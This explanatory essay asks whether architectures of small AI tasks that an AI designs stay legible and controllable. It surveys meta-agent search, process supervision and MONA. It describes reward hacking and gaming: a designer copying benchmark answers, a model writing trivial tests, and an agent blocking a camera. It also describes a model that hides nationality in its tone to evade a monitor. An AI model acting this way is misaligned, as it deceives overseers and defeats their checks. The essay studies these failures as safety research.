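# Whether AI-designed systems of small tasks can be kept legible and safe

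## What it means for an AI system to design a system of small tasks

A large language model can do a job in one step, such as answering a typed question. Many AI systems instead split the job into small tasks, give each task to its own component (usually a model call with its own instructions, sometimes ordinary code), and pass results from one component to the next until they have an answer. The architecture of such a system is the set of components, the order in which they run, what passes between them and how the system checks results. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines "workflow structure" in much the same way.

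Until recently people designed these architectures by hand, but now an AI often does it. Meta-optimisation means using an AI system to design or improve the architecture of another AI system, or of itself. The AI that proposes the designs is called the designer, or in many papers the "meta agent".

Small tasks are attractive partly because a person can read them. A system is legible if a reviewer can tell what each part does, why it is there and what would change if someone altered it. People disagree about whether a system stays legible when an AI designs it, and about whether the AI itself stays under control.

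### A literature review on iron supplements

Ought, the research organisation that started the AI research assistant Elicit, has an example small enough to keep in view. Somebody wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. They might go about it roughly like this:

1. Clarify the question. What kind of iron, what benefits, and what finding would settle the decision?
2. Search for candidate papers.
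3. Screen each study. Does it address this question, in people similar to the one asking? Is it a randomised trial, or a meta-analysis of trials?
4. Judge the study's risk of bias, and look for glaring critiques of it.
5. Throw out every study that fails on any count, and synthesise the rest into an answer.
6. If nothing is left, relax the question and search again.

Ought concedes that this is far from a great process, but each line can become a component. The bias check, for instance, needs only one paper and a standard to judge it by. It doesn't require information about who is asking or what the other papers found, and a person can check whether a handful of its verdicts are sound. Ought describes the basic problem as reducing a long task to short ones that are "independently meaningful", an approach it calls factored cognition. People can then demonstrate and correct each short task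 separately.

### Three ways to get an architecture

The obvious way is for a person to write it, as above. Elicit now sells a systematic-review product that works like this, with search, screening, extraction and synthesis as set stages, and with a stated reason and a supporting quotation for every paper it excludes. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a similar pipeline in which the AI has slightly more to do. People lay out the stages and say in conversation which studies should count, and an agent turns that into the screening instructions. The AI is writing *inside* the components there, while the architecture stays as people made it. (Yue and colleagues draw the same line between changing a component's settings and changing the structure around it. Some methods do both.)

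Alternatively, an AI writes the architecture once, for the task at hand. Ought anticipated this: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." Elicit's Research Agent asks the user a few clarifying questions, breaks the request into a plan and carries it out step by step. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes Claude Code, a coding agent, writing its own multi-agent script for a job. Given the iron question, such a planner might decide to read product labels as well as trials, or to leave out the bias check. That exact plan would have no track record, so any confidence in it has to come from reading it or from trusting the planner.

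The remaining way is search, in which an AI writes many versions of the review, a program runs each one on questions with known answers, and the version with the best score is kept. In *GRAFT* (2026), each candidate is an executable Python program that receives a fitness score based on a fixed validation set, and the method returns the highest-scoring candidate in the final population.

These last two differ in when the structure is fixed. A search normally produces a reusable template before deployment, which Yue and colleagues call static. A planner makes a structure for one run, which they call dynamic. *HierFlow* (2026) similarly distinguishes "task-level" methods, which search offline for one general workflow, from "query-level" methods, which make a workflow for each question. Hybrids also exist, in which developers train a workflow generator offline and the generator then produces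 a new plan for every input.

This determines what a reviewer can read. Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template from the graph a given run used and from the trace, the record of states, actions, results and costs. In the iron review, the template includes the rule about relaxing the question. The graph for one person's run may include two passes through that loop, and the trace lists the searches and verdicts. If the template is hand-written or found by search, someone can read the design once, carefully, before use. With a planner, there may be no template beyond a stock of building blocks and a policy for combining them, so a reviewer has to read a new design for every run or leave it unread.

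### The search loop

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) summarizes the common form of the search in a few lines of pseudocode. The search goes as follows when it is used to design the iron review.

1. **Archive.** Start with a few known designs and their scores. These might be the six-step review and a single prompt that simply asks a model for the answer.
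2. **Choice of context.** Pick which past designs to show the designer. El and colleagues try three rules: show everything found so far, show only the original starting designs, or show the seven best scorers as "parents".
3. **New design.** The designer, itself a language model, writes a new version as code, revises it and debugs it by running it.
4. **Evaluation.** Run the new version on a set of example questions and record how it does on each.
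5. **Return to the archive.** Store the design with its scores and go back to step 2, until the rounds run out.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which gave this line of research its name, describes any such method by three elements. The first, the *search space*, is the set of designs the method can express. A designer that may only reword instructions can never move the bias check ahead of the screening. One that may write arbitrary code, as in the paper's own Meta Agent Search, can in theory produce any design. In *MoMHa* (2026), which falls between the two, the designer makes one structural change per round from a fixed list.

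The *search algorithm* is how the method explores that space, in particular how it divides its effort between refining what already works and trying something unusual. The choice of context in step 2 is part of the search algorithm.

The *evaluation function* turns a design into a score, usually its accuracy on held-back example questions. Hu and colleagues note that the score could also include cost, speed or safety, and *MoMHa* combines accuracy, safety and token use (roughly, how much text the models process) in a single reward. Yue and colleagues add other evidence that methods use to accept or revise a design: automatic verifiers (such as unit tests), preferences between candidates, and feedback from traces.

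Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the objective out. Their method searches over harnesses, a harness being the code around a model that decides what the model sees, which tools it has and how its outputs are used. In simplified notation, the aim is to find the harness *H* with the largest value of

$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\tau, x) \,\right]$$

The designer holds the model *M* fixed and draws tasks *x* from the kind of work that matters. *M* runs on each task inside a harness *H*, and the function *r* scores the record *τ* of the run. The designer chooses the harness with the highest average score. Yue and colleagues' more general version subtracts a penalty for cost from the score.

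Neither expression includes a term for how easy *H* is to read. Two harnesses with the same expected score are equally good by this standard, even if one is much harder to read than the other. One could add a term for legibility, but that would require a way to measure legibility, and the search would then optimize for that measure too.

The designer can know much more than the score. In *Meta-Harness*, the designer is a coding agent with a folder of the source code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate, and it chooses what to open. It can therefore form a view of why a design failed before it proposes the next one. A typical run goes through about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the scores still determine which ones count as the best at the end.

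Step 4 of the loop has to run a program to score it, so a fully automatic loop runs programs before any person has read them. El and colleagues warn that such systems are hard to audit or control before deployment when they are part of automated design loops.

### Judging the steps or judging the results

Ought places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process supervision to outcome supervision. In process supervision, people judge the steps on their own merits, before they know the outcome. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. They had no earlier James Webb telescopes whose success rate they could measure. In outcome supervision, final results determine how good a system is judged to be and which of its parts should change. Ordinary neural-network training works this way. An algorithm adjusts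 the weights to reduce the measured error, without anyone considering what each weight is for.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between. For example, a question-answering system might have separate components for writing web queries, pulling out relevant passages and summarising them. Its developers could train each component on human demonstrations of its task. They could also keep the components but train the query-writer to produce whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers, which moves the system some way towards the outcome end.

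Ought prefers process because outcome measures encourage gaming and because many long tasks have no available outcome. The iron review has the second problem. We may never learn whether iron was good for this particular person, and certainly not in time to score sixty versions of the review. A search would need a substitute measure, such as agreement with published reviews, and would then favour designs that score well on it.

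(The term has a tangled history. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it from the writer Holden Karnofsky back to Ought, with Paul Christiano as the main source of the idea. Karnofsky's version, which now also goes by the name MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", rests on different ingredients from Ought's. Ought's depends on breaking the task into parts that people understand.)

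In a system that an AI designed, the distinction applies both to the components and to the design layer, which consists of the designer and the procedure that scores, selects and keeps its designs. People can supervise the two differently, and assuming that they are supervised the same way causes a good deal of confusion.

Suppose a search produces a version of the iron review with a new component that asks whether a study's funder sells supplements. Its instructions are a sentence of plain English. A reviewer can check some of its verdicts against the papers and correct the bad ones, which is a clear example of process supervision. But the design layer kept the component because the score rose when it was added. Funding may really predict unreliable trials, or the component may happen to exclude a few papers that the benchmark's answer key also left out. The selection procedure does not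 distinguish between these cases. The designer may well have written down a reason for adding the component (Hu and colleagues have theirs describe each idea before coding it), but that reason did not determine whether the component was kept.

The reverse mismatch can also occur, when a person lays out the stages by careful argument and then trains one of them purely on results. Eric Drexler describes AI as a collection of services, and Ought interprets this as a similar arrangement, with clearly defined roles on the large scale and outcome-based training within each service.

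Ought's condition for safety requires people to understand the role of each component. It also requires that each component was built either by someone who had arguments that it would fill that role, or by something whose behaviour people also understand. A search that keeps whatever scores best does not meet this condition merely because its output is easy to read.

### Legible parts, a legible whole, a designer within its limits

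Even a single trained model can be transparent in several senses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency of the individual parts, of the whole model and of the training algorithm. A similar distinction helps for AI-designed systems of small tasks, with a change to the last item.

Legibility is easiest to check in individual components. A reviewer of the bias check, for example, reads its instructions, looks at its inputs and outputs, and asks what would change without it.

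That does not guarantee that the *whole* is legible. A model passes Lipton's strict test if a person could take the inputs and work through every step in reasonable time. He points out that an unwieldy list of rules can fail this test, even though people think of such rules as interpretable. Interactions between components can also make a system hard to follow, even one as small as the iron review. Suppose the asker is a healthy man in his thirties. The screening finds no suitable trials, the last step relaxes the question, and after a couple of rounds the synthesis gives a clear, well-supported answer about iron for anaemic women. Every component followed its instructions. To see the fault, a reviewer has to notice that the question changed between rounds and that no component was responsible for comparing the final question with the original one.

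Whether the *designer* stays within its limits is a separate matter again. Lipton's third kind of transparency concerns how well people understand a learning algorithm, for example whether they can prove that it will settle on a single solution. With a designer that writes and runs code, there is also the plainer issue of whether it keeps to the rules. Lee and colleagues tell theirs which files it may and may not modify, and they keep the final test results from it. Imagine a designer that copies the benchmark's known answers into the search component of the iron review. That would be harness tampering, a change that makes results look better without real improvement. It is one form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The code that did it could be short and perfectly clear. Conversely, a designer could respect every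 rule and still deliver forty components that nobody can follow as a system. (Lee and colleagues remark that *Meta-Harness* is itself a harness, so nothing in principle stops a designer from working on its own code, and then the limits may be among the things it can rewrite.)

The literature contains three views of AI-designed systems of small tasks. Ought hopes that people can supervise the process of design as they would that of any other task. Hu and colleagues expect designs written as program code to be mostly readable, and therefore easier to debug and make safe. The pessimistic view, which Ought itself raises as a danger, is that competition for better results makes these systems less legible, because one can nearly always raise a score by letting the parts depart from the roles that made them understandable.

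## The view that design is one more task whose process can be supervised

Deciding how to split up a job is also a task, with an input and an output that a person can inspect. For the iron review, the input is the user's question and the output is a list of steps with a reason for each. A person can write such lists for twenty other health questions and give them to a model as demonstrations. When the model plans the iron review, the person can read the plan before it runs, notice that the bias check is missing, and add it. They would supervise the bias check itself in much the same way. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made this case in 2022. They argue that the builder of a system can do the splitting, but that the approach scales better if the system does it on the fly.

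If that is right, a designer doesn't need a benchmark to find out which designs are good, and people don't have to trust the designer more than they trust any other component. If a design is too large to check at a glance, several components can divide the work of designing it. One proposes the steps, another checks whether each step makes sense alone, and a third checks whether the steps together still answer the original question. The third check would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake in the iron review, which started with a healthy man and ended with anaemic women.

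### Handing over the splitting

The idea is older than Ought's essay. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for training models on tasks that no person can perform or judge as a whole. The method assumes that a person can break such a task into smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can divide that job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can do a piece as small as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

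Training then repeats a cycle. A human expert *H* receives a question, asks several copies of the current model *X* sub-questions, and combines their answers. This team, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, does a little better than *X* alone, and *X* learns to predict the team's answers. The improved *X* then makes the next team better. To save the expert's time, another model learns to imitate how the expert chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it replaces the expert in generating training data for *X*.

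That imitator is an early version of a designer trained by process supervision. It learns from demonstrations of splitting questions, and the scheme has no score for the final answer. The way the expert chooses and combines the pieces sets the standard for a good answer. Christiano and colleagues add that once *X* is very sophisticated, people might delegate even the search for a useful sub-question to it.

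Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned all five nearly as fast as with ordinary training on the right answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of splitting, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a model to design, since it suggests that learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. But a hand-coded algorithm played the part of the human expert, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split messy real questions well, as the researchers acknowledge.

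Iterated amplification also differs from Ought's proposal in a way that matters a good deal for legibility. It splits tasks only to produce training data. The finished model answers in one step without splitting the task, perhaps by a route quite unlike the expert's. Ought wants the steps to remain in the running system, where a person can inspect them.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) also keeps the parts separate. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of task-focused services can collectively have general intelligence, with no single agent in charge. One of these services develops new services, guided by concrete human goals and by models that predict what people would approve of. Drexler argues that optimising an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. An order for a better bias check, for example, has a budget and a delivery date, and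 a designer can fill it without having any goals that outlast the order.

By 2023 Drexler had adapted this picture to large language models, under the name "role architectures". One model can play many roles, often with only a change of instructions, and designing role architectures is one of them. Some instances propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry them out or revise them as results come in. People choose among the plans with the help of AI evaluations and explanations. The roles are episodic, meaning a model starts each task from the same fixed state and carries nothing over to the next.

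For the iron review, one instance might propose three architectures. Several others would look for faults in them, a person would pick one, and fresh instances would run its components. Drexler assumes only that the models usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes, not that they are well aligned. The architecture therefore has to limit how much depends on any one proposal or judgement.

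The search loops now in use only partly fit this description. Lee and colleagues' designer can consult all its earlier candidates, so its work is not strictly episodic. Drexler allows for this in narrow tasks, such as an engineering AI adding designs to a library, provided that people can audit what the memory contains. A folder of source code and traces probably qualifies. The larger difference is that the search loop selects candidates by score, whereas in Drexler's scheme a person selects the plan.

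### People in the designer's seat

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, ran a very similar loop at Ought with human designers. They began with a minimal split of a task, ran it on papers for which they had correct answers, and scored the results. They read the traces to find which component had failed, then repaired it by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its instructions. Then they ran everything again. To make the traces readable, they built ICE, an open-source tool that shows the inputs and outputs of every model call in a run.

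One of their tasks, part of a bias check, was to determine from a paper on a randomised trial whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's method at the time ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to a language model. For 71% of 48 test papers, it was right about whether there was a placebo. In all 14 errors, it missed a placebo, and the ranking step had failed to pick out the passage that stated the fact most clearly. The fault was in the selection of text, so the developers changed the method to ask the question about each paragraph and then combine the answers.

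They also added a second route, modelled on how they read such papers themselves. It listed the trial's groups of participants, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. With both routes, accuracy rose to 98%.

| Task | Test items | Elicit's method | After iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
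| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The samples are small, but the gains are large and were all measured on papers that the developers had held back for testing. For the last row, Reppert and colleagues did most of their iterating on medical trials, then applied the best design to a different field, where it again performed best. A design with an understandable rationale may carry over to new material better than one that merely fits a benchmark, but they did not compare the two kinds.

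The case studies support the view in one important respect, because splitting a question that no one could score produced parts that people could. Anyone with the paper can check whether a trial used a placebo, for example, even though nobody can say whether iron was good for a particular person.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that good reasons are enough to pick a good design. When the developers looked at the traces of the improved placebo system, they found that nearly all of the gain came from asking the question about every paragraph. The part that copied the developers' own way of reading contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, so it returned "unclear". A crude keyword search scored 94% on the same question, though only 10% on describing the placebo. In another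 task, the developers added a sensible-sounding step that reread the selected paragraphs together and dropped the redundant ones, but it lowered accuracy on the comparison groups from 78% to 70%.

In each of these cases the developers had the correct answers, which is how they learned that a plausible idea had not worked. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor was the human developer, who always had access to the right answer. Their loop therefore mixes the two kinds of supervision. The developers used results to decide where to look and to check whether a repair had worked, but they chose the repair based on their own understanding of the failure.

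Reppert and colleagues expected models to eventually take over the whole loop, including splitting tasks, analysing errors and making repairs. In 2023, they listed faster iteration, cheaper and more complex decompositions, and debugging tools that a model could operate among the things still missing. Lee and colleagues' designer already does much of that debugging. Reppert and colleagues hoped that people could still understand, at least in principle, how such systems solve their tasks after machines had taken over nearly all of the splitting and supervising.

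### A system that turns down bad changes to itself

A model that runs this loop has an easy way to raise the score, which is to alter components until they no longer do what their names suggest. Ought argues that a sufficiently advanced process-based system could refuse such changes without outside help:

1. Every action the system takes comes from a suggester, which also gives reasons why the action is good.
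2. The suggester may propose a local change, say to some weights, purely because it improves overall results on some metric, even though it makes the system less modular and harder to interpret.
3. Another part of the system examines the proposal and its reasons, and looks for errors before they can matter.
4. This evaluator weighs the costs and benefits. It rejects the change, because afterwards the component would no longer have a clear role that makes sense independently of the overall objective.

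Suppose the iron review has been running for some months and users rate its answers. The suggester proposes relaxing the bias check so that it passes more studies, citing higher ratings in a trial of the change. The increase is quite believable, because the synthesis can give a firmer answer with more studies to draw on, and people tend to like firm answers.

A "pass" currently means that the study's methods meet a stated standard, but after the change it would mean that including studies like this one tends to please users. The evaluator rejects the change because a reviewer could no longer tell from a single paper whether a verdict was correct, since that would depend on the synthesis and its readers.

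The suggester could instead make the same proposal for a different reason. It could argue that the current standard fails any trial in which participants knew what they were taking, which matters when they report how tired they feel but much less when the outcome is their blood iron level. On this argument, the check should pass unblinded trials that measure blood levels. A reviewer can assess this argument about bias without knowing anything about ratings, and an evaluator that follows the rule should accept the proposal if the argument is sound. Two identical edits can therefore deserve opposite verdicts because of the reasons behind them, but the ordinary search loop has no way to take those reasons into account.

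It also exposes a weakness, which is that the suggester may have found the edit by looking at ratings and thought of the argument about blood tests afterwards. If the argument is good, one such edit does little harm. But there are probably dozens of defensible ways to adjust a bias standard, some stricter and some laxer. A suggester that proposes only the ones that raise ratings, each with its own honest-sounding reason, can move the check a long way towards pleasing users without breaking the rule in any single proposal. To notice this, an evaluator would need to look at the whole history of changes and know which alternatives the suggester had left out.

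Ought concedes part of this. Its argument assumes a fairly bright line between components that have a clear role of their own and components that don't, and its own examples show how hard that line is to draw. One of them is a search engine that judges each result by separate questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field. As a reasonable compromise between process and outcome, Ought suggests fitting the weights that combine those judgements to users' scores. Every judgement keeps its meaning there, and only the mixture depends on what users like. But a threshold in the bias check is also just a number, and it is not obvious why users may set the one and not the other. (One could answer that the mixing weights never claimed to mean anything. That is a fair distinction, but it takes some thought to apply, and a designer will produce borderline cases faster than people produce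 precedents.)

The fourth step has a related difficulty, because Ought's wording implies both that the evaluator weighs costs against benefits and that the rule about roles is absolute. If the evaluator does weigh them, a large enough improvement in results should outweigh some loss of clarity, but an absolute rule leaves nothing to weigh. Only the absolute version would keep a system process-based over thousands of changes, because a system that allows exceptions whenever they are worth it will accumulate them.

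Ought calls its conclusion an "attractor", a state that a system tends to return to after small disturbances, but accepts that it seems able to survive a much narrower range of disturbances than systems built on outcomes. The argument also covers only individual systems and includes no reason why other developers would build the same way. But Ought doesn't think perfection is necessary. It would settle for most systems being largely process-based, with a little outcome-based optimisation, around the time that AI transforms the economy.

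### Paying the designer in approval

Ought's four steps describe how a suggester and an evaluator should behave, but not how to train them to behave that way. If developers reward the suggester whenever results later improve, it will learn to make proposals that get past the evaluator and raise the score. The most developed alternative is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worked it out for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward.

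In each situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the action *a* with the largest value of

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected total of all later rewards, where *γ* is a number no larger than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Because of this second term, the model can learn to do something at step 1 whose only purpose is to make a high score easy at step 5. MONA removes the term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

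$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with what comes later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only plans whose purpose the overseer can understand.

Two of the experiments used language models (versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, and later for passing them, but nothing checked whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. Both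 versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model learned to write tests.

The second experiment involves something closer to a hidden message. The model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly set off the monitor, but it learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone to decide. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not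 affect its decisions.

The remaining experiment takes place on a small grid monitored by a camera, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent does not.

Designing an architecture involves the same two steps, a proposal and then a score. Under MONA, a reviewer would read the design and its stated reasons before anyone ran it, estimate how useful it would be, and reward the designer based on that estimate. The designer would then gain nothing from a component that raised the score for reasons the reviewer couldn't see. The component in the earlier example, which checks who funded a study, would earn credit if the reviewer believed that a study's funding source predicts whether it is unreliable, but not for happening to match the benchmark's answer key.

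The details of the approval matter a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues tried one version in which a frozen model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and the result served as the approval for the rewriting. The hidden message came back, because the rewriting model learned which tone would sway the frozen one. They go on to rank six ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe. Applied to a designer, the ranking would look roughly like this:

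| How the reviewer arrives at approval | What it would mean for the iron review |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | Approve only designs the reviewer could carry through personally |
| Predict how useful the action will be, without watching what follows | Read the design and its reasons, and estimate its value before any run |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Rely on a forecast, which may be high because the predictor foresees a trick and doesn't mention it |
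| Finish the task themselves in a simulation and use the result | Follow the design by hand and score the answer, so a design gains by nudging the person who follows it |
| Let the AI finish the task in a simulation and use the result | Run the design on benchmark questions and approve the high scorers |
| Let the AI finish the task in the real world and use the result | Release the design and approve it if users rate it well |

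The experiments that worked used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. The usual search for architectures corresponds to the fifth, which they say gives up most of the benefit. Adding human sign-off to that search therefore achieves little if the reviewer sees the benchmark result first and approves whatever did well.

MONA needs some adapting here, because most of these searches never train the designer. Scores affect the designer only through the archive and the choice of context. A faithful version of MONA would have to replace the score in both places and in the final selection.

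Farquhar and colleagues did not try rewarding a designer of AI systems by approval. Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use such designers, but they choose which designs to keep by their scores. The case for rewarding a designer by approval therefore rests on an analogy with models that write tests and rewrite loan applications. The analogy is good in at least one respect, because a designer that can influence its own evaluation is in nearly the same position as a model that writes its own tests.

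MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but approval can still reward a single step that fools the overseer. A complete architecture of forty components, delivered at once, is a single step and probably too big for anybody to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for a designer would mean one modest change at a time, much as *MoMHa* already works. They also warn that letting a model explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step tricks more likely. Ought's suggester always explains itself, so its training would reward persuasive explanations along with good ones.

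In practice, a model would probably have to learn to give all this approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests this on the grid with the boxes. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval led to none. When a model learned to give the approval, the best run also showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and the low figure may reflect too little training. Still, the lack of hacking is so far weak support for learned approval, because the agent rarely accomplished anything.

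Even a good overseer would miss some good designs. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because no overseer would have approved it. Reppert and colleagues' developers also had the opposite problem. They would have approved the placebo route that copied their own reading, but that route turned out to be nearly useless. A designer that depends on approval alone would therefore miss some good designs and accept some bad ones.

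### Why maintainers would keep the rule

In a reply to Ought's essay, Ivan Vendrov accepted that an evaluator with a rule about clear roles would keep a system process-based, but he doubted that anyone would install one. The people who maintain a real system are under strong pressure to improve its results, and the evaluator would reject changes that improve them, such as changes that raise ratings in the iron example.

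This is the most damaging point against the self-regulation argument, because the four steps begin with the rule already in place. They show that a system with the rule would keep it, but not why it would have the rule in the first place. The advice in *MONA* supports this point. Farquhar and colleagues expected their method to reduce performance and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, for which they preferred closer monitoring.

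Maintainers have some reasons to keep components' roles clear. A component tuned to last year's users may fail on new ones, and a maintainer who no longer knows what it does will have trouble repairing it. Ought adds that laws on algorithmic transparency could require clear roles, and that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will probably switch to process-based ones for high-stakes uses, provided someone has learned to build them by then. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That may keep the choice between whole plans in human hands, but a person who approves relaxing a bias check is unlikely to see it as a strategic decision.

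Vendrov gave another reason modular systems might win. A robot arm could run on one network trained from camera image to motor command, or on a general vision network joined to a general movement network. The second arrangement may be much cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training each part. Sharing could also protect the bias check. If two hundred different reviews use the same one, nobody can retune it to please the users of the iron review without affecting the other 199. However, the saving depends on parts being expensive to make, and Vendrov limited his point to conditions in which training costs dominate. If a designer can write a new bias check for one product in a paragraph of English, at almost no cost, there is much less reason to share one.

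## The view that architectures written as code stay readable

A bias check that a designer writes for a single product, at almost no cost, is still a paragraph of English. Anybody can read it, try it on a paper they know well and change it. The second view of AI-designed systems builds on this readability. Under this view, a designer may keep whatever scores best, even if nobody supervised how it came up with the idea, so long as it delivers program code and plain-language instructions that people can read, test and rerun. The main support for this view is Hu and colleagues' expectation that program code will mostly be readable.

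The claim that code stays readable rests on a comparison with other ways to represent a design. Several earlier methods treated an architecture as a network of model calls and adjusted the connections between them, which leaves a reviewer with a diagram and some numbers instead of a program with loops, conditions and comments. A review of the work, published on the blog emptysqua.re, accepts at least this point, since the discovered agents are very short Python programs.

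The view requires much less than Ought's condition for safety, which also covers how each component was made. On this view, the designer can be completely opaque as long as people can inspect and test the code it produces, just as a company can inspect and test software on delivery without having supervised the programmers.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues' designer writes only a little code for each design. Their framework, under 100 lines long, handles chores such as sending prompts to a model and sorting out the replies. The designer fills in one function, called "forward", which takes in a question and returns an answer. Inside that function it can make any number of model calls, in any order and with any instructions. The search then follows the loop described earlier, with some particulars of its own:

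1. The archive normally starts with well-known hand-made designs and their scores. One has a model reason step by step, and another has several model calls debate the answer.
2. The designer reads the archive and returns its thinking, a name for the new design and the complete code. The prompt asks for "interestingly new agents" and suggests borrowing from academic papers, including papers in other fields.
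3. The designer then reviews its proposal twice. In the first round it considers whether the design really differs from those in the archive, whether the code does what it is supposed to do, and whether any steps are redundant. In the second it revises the code using a list of common mistakes.
4. The program runs on validation questions. If it crashes, the designer sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
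5. The design goes into the archive with its score, even if the score is poor.

Weak designs turned out to be useful. In one run, three ideas about feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12 without raising the score much, and the best design later combined them.

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced the designs, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each search lasted 25 or 30 rounds and cost about $300 to $500. The table gives results on held-out test questions. The reading comprehension row shows an F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

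| Domain | Best hand-made design | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Many school and professional subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but those in the last two rows are within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer the questions in those two rows, however well a program organised its work. In mathematics the search did best when it started without hand-made examples, so those examples may have narrowed what the designer tried.

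The designs also worked on other problems. The best agent from the mathematics search scored 69.5% on a different set of school mathematics problems, against 43.6% for the best hand-made design. These models are now old, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but they showed that a model could write architectures that beat the standard ones of the time.

Hu and colleagues claim that automated design can produce "explicit, interpretable workflows", which people can control and audit more easily. They thought it highly unlikely that the models they used would write overtly malicious code, but recognised that the generated code could still do damage by mistake. They therefore ran all generated programs in isolated containers, inspected them by hand for harmful behaviour and put warnings in the published code. Only the manual inspection depends on the code being readable, since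 the containers protect the computer even if nobody understands the program.

### Reading a discovered agent

Hu and colleagues print the best agent from their search on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. The designer named it "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". With GPT-3.5 it solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design. The program is about 65 lines long, and its names and comments describe five steps:

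1. Five model calls each write a small program for transforming the grids. The agent runs each program on the puzzle's examples and drops any that gets none of them right.
2. Another call gives "human-like feedback" on each surviving program, with attention to common mistakes and good practice.
3. An Efficiency Expert, a Readability Expert and a Simplicity Expert comment on each program as well.
4. The agent merges the feedback, removes redundancy and asks a refinement component to improve the program, three times over.
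5. It ranks the results by how many examples they solve and shows the best three to a final component, which writes the program that produces the answer.

This takes a couple of minutes to read and seems clear, if a little strange. As the emptysqua.re review points out, ARC checks only whether the final grid is right, so a program's efficiency and readability shouldn't matter.

The three experts differ only in their names, which are never sent to the model. Each model component in the framework has a name and a role, and the role goes into the opening line of its prompt. The agent's code sets one component's name to "Efficiency Expert" but leaves its role at the default, "helpful assistant". It does the same for the other two experts and gives all three the same instruction.

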